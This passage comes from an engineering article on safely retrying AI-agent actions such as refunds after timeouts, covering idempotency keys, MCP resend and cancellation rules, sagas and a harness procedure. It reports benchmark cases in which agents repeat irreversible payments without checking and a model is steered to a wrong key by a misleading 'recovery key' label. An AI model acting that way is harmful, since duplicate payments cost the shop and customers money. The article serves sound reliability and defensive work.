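| Wait 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 minutes | 42%, 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 minutes | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 minutes | 67%, 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 91%, 0.9 minutes | 92%, 0.9 minutes |

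Waiting two minutes worked better than using keys when the delay was short and fixed, because agents sometimes left the key off the first attempt. Waiting suits a shop whose payment company promises to finish or drop every request within two minutes.

When delays were unpredictable, even waiting an hour was less reliable than using a key and took about 55 times as long. The exact percentages depend on the delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will miss some requests if delays have no upper limit.

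### A label can lead a model to the wrong key

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, tested a single decision after a timeout, with the model's reasoning mode switched off. The prompt gave the key of the original request and explained that sending it again was safe, while any other key could cause a duplicate. In some versions, it also displayed a second key, which was of no use. Only the description of the useless key changed:

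| Description of the useless key | GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key | Used the wrong key | Left the outcome unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key shown | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

The results were similar with three more phrasings of each kind. Luna reused the right key in 27 of 120 decisions when the phrasing included "recovery key", and in 113 of 120 when it was neutral. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time in the original test.

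The word "recovery" probably suggested that the key was meant for this situation, although we can't separate the effect of that word from the rest of the phrase. The study covers four software tasks, and the problem appeared in one model. But a support agent could easily come across an old key in a log or an earlier tool result, which is another reason to let the harness choose the key.

Liu and colleagues also explain why testers shouldn't judge a retry only by its result. A retry is justified if it reuses a valid key, or if there is proof that the original request has ended without effect and can't run later. Luna's 11 retries with the wrong key would each have worked if the original had never run. A test that simulated only that case would have marked all 11 as correct, even though the decision to retry was unsafe.

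A safe choice in a one-decision test doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in a longer task. In a supporting test without keys, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, where it could keep working, the same model duplicated 65% of late writes. The tasks and settings differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Having the harness check before a retry

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026), a program around the tool, rather than the model, checks whether the intended change happened after a call times out. The program allows one retry if the change is missing, and it sends a key with every attempt.

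They compared this with an ordinary agent on two tasks, using one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. At the highest fault level, the ordinary agent caused duplicates in 72% of runs, and the program reduced that to 20%. The share of successful runs rose from 64% to 100%.

The comparison overstates the program's benefit, because the ordinary agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In LIMBO, the stronger models already checked on their own, and a similar program barely improved their results. Such a program is most useful to teams that run cheaper models.

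A smaller test separated the effect of checking from that of retrying. Agents that never checked whether the action had taken effect succeeded in about 58% of runs, those that checked and then retried in 72%, and those that checked but never retried in 80%. The last two results are too close to show that retrying does harm, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from finding out that the action has already happened.

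The check has to cover the whole result. A program that only checks that a refund record exists would accept one with the wrong amount. The paper's keys are computed from the agent, the action, its arguments and a block of time, which can cause two problems. If the harness recomputes the key after the block ends, the retry gets a different one. And if an employee wants two separate refunds of 20 euros on one order within the same block, both get the same key and the second never happens. Storing one key for each intended refund avoids both problems.

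### MCP's resend rule

Before July 2026, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client that lost its connection could reconnect and collect the rest of a reply. The current version of the protocol removed that feature, so the client must now send the call again under a new ID.

The rule makes servers simpler, because they no longer have to store replies for clients that might come back. It is harmless when the request only reads an order. But when the request is a refund, the payment may have gone through even though the client lost the reply, and a harness that follows the rule automatically could pay twice. The rule makes no exception for tools that move money, so it is safer to follow it only on how to repeat a request, and to decide separately whether to repeat it.

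Because the request ID differs on every attempt, the tool needs an idempotency key as well:

```
attempt   request ID   idempotency key      reply
1         2            refund-A-1042-1      connection lost
2         3            refund-A-1042-1      paid, refund re-7781
```

MCP has no standard field for this key, so the tool's developer has to add it as an ordinary argument, like the order number and the amount. A harness can't add the key on its own, because the server may reject or ignore an argument that the tool doesn't define.

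An agent also can't find out whether an action took effect by cancelling the request. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends that a client cancel a request that times out. For servers on the internet, the client does this by closing the connection. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat any lost connection as a cancellation, even if the network caused it. The server should then stop work, but it can ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or can't stop. It must not send anything further about the request, so the client can't tell which of these happened.

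A local server can still reply after a cancellation, but the client is supposed to ignore the reply. If the cancelled call was a refund and the reply shows that it went through, the harness should at least log the reply.

A standard field for keys may take a while. *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026), a draft change to one of MCP's programming kits, proposed one in March after discussions in the project's financial services group. A maintainer closed the draft the same day because the specification has to define a field before the kits can use it, and added that the project had put off keys to a later proposal, which nobody had yet filed. The project's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), updated on 16 November, doesn't list keys, although unlisted work can still make it into a release. A separate IETF draft, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), would standardise keys for web requests in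 general.

A developer can also split the refund into two tools. The first creates a draft refund and returns its number, without moving any money. The second pays the draft with that number. If the reply from the first tool goes missing, the harness can create another draft, and the unused one moves no money. If the reply from the second goes missing, the harness can retry the payment with the same number, because the server pays each draft only once. The draft's number therefore works as an idempotency key. This design is consistent with the Model Context Protocol, which suggests that servers return such a number when one call depends on another.

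### Undoing a mistake

If an action is easy to undo, a duplicate matters less. Databases can undo changes through transactions, which group several changes so that either all take effect or none do. Until the transaction ends, other users can't see the changes and the database can discard them. The payment company and the email server aren't part of the shop's database, so the shop can't include them in a transaction.

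For actions across several systems, engineers use compensating actions, which are new actions that reverse the effect of earlier ones. A sequence of steps with a compensating action for each is called a saga. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. For the refund, they could look like this:

| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
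|---|---|---|
| Mark the order as "refund pending" | Remove the mark | Only the log entry |
| Pay the customer 60 euros | Charge the customer 60 euros | Two entries on the customer's statement, and perhaps a declined card |
| Mark the order as refunded | Change the mark back | Only the log entry |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | The first email |

The email server has already handed the message to another company's system, and the customer may have read it. A correction can fix a false impression, but it can't delete the message or undo anything the customer has done in response. If the first email contained another customer's address, a correction can't make that address private again.

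Several projects have adapted these ideas for agents. GoEX, by Patil and colleagues (2024), argues for software that can undo an agent's actions and limit the damage from those it can't undo. According to Li, SagaLLM, by Chang and Geng (2025), and Atomix, by Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), run agents' calls as transactions or pair them with compensating actions. AgentRewind, by Zhuang and colleagues (2026), can return an agent's conversation and files to an earlier point. It treats calls to outside systems as irreversible. When the agent repeats the same steps, AgentRewind supplies the recorded replies instead of making the calls again.

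None of these systems removes the uncertainty after a timeout. An agent that doesn't know whether a refund went through also doesn't know whether there is anything to undo. If it charges the customer 60 euros to reverse a refund that never happened, it takes money the shop isn't owed. The compensating charge can also time out, so it needs its own idempotency key.

The model can't be relied on to take extra care with actions it can't undo. After an unclear failure, agents in LIMBO repeated irreversible writes without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the agents showed no sign of being more careful with irreversible writes.

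The shop can reduce the need to undo actions by putting irreversible steps last. The harness should send the email only after the payment service has confirmed the refund. It could also hold each email for a few minutes so that an employee can stop it, as Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours.

### A procedure for an uncertain refund

The shop can build the following steps into its harness, so that they don't depend on the model's judgement:

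1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates an idempotency key and writes it to the log with the order, the amount and the time. Only then does it send the request.
2. If no reply arrives, it marks the refund as "unknown" in the shop's database. This stops other agents and employees from refunding the order. It also holds back the email.
3. If the service supports keys, the harness sends the identical request with the same key, with longer and longer pauses, until it gets a reply or the key is about to expire.
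4. If the service doesn't support keys, the harness looks for the refund in the payment company's records. It should match the time and any reference number as well as the amount, since a colleague may have made another 60-euro refund. If it finds the refund, it doesn't send another.
5. If it finds nothing and the payment company guarantees a maximum processing time, the harness waits that long from the moment it sent the request, plus the time the records need to catch up. It looks again and sends a new request only if the refund is still missing.
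6. In every other case, it stops and asks a person.

Writes that set a value, such as marking an order as refunded, are usually safe to repeat without an idempotency key. The harness should still check that nothing else has changed the value since the first attempt, or the retry could overwrite a newer change.

The person must be able to find out more than the agent can. LIMBO's simulated operator knew the true outcome of every failed write, but a shop employee who opens the payment company's website may see the same records the agent has already read. If those records show nothing, the employee should ask the payment company whether the request is still in progress. The harness can help by supplying the time of the request, the amount, the order number and the result of each look-up.

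Asking about every uncertain refund may cost more than it saves. Suppose there is a 1% chance, after an empty look-up, that the original request is still on its way. Sending a 60-euro refund again then costs the shop 60 cents on average, less than a few minutes of an employee's time. For a 6,000-euro refund, the average cost is 60 euros, which clearly justifies a phone call. The shop could let the harness repeat small refunds and look for duplicates in the payment company's daily report.

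That calculation fails during an outage at the payment company, when hundreds of requests may be queued and nearly every retry becomes a duplicate. The harness should therefore count uncertain refunds across the whole shop and stop retrying them after more than a handful in an hour.

The employee also needs to know when the outcome is unknown. Because there is a record of the timeout in the harness, the harness itself can add a line to the agent's answer: "The payment service has not confirmed this refund. Do not send it again."
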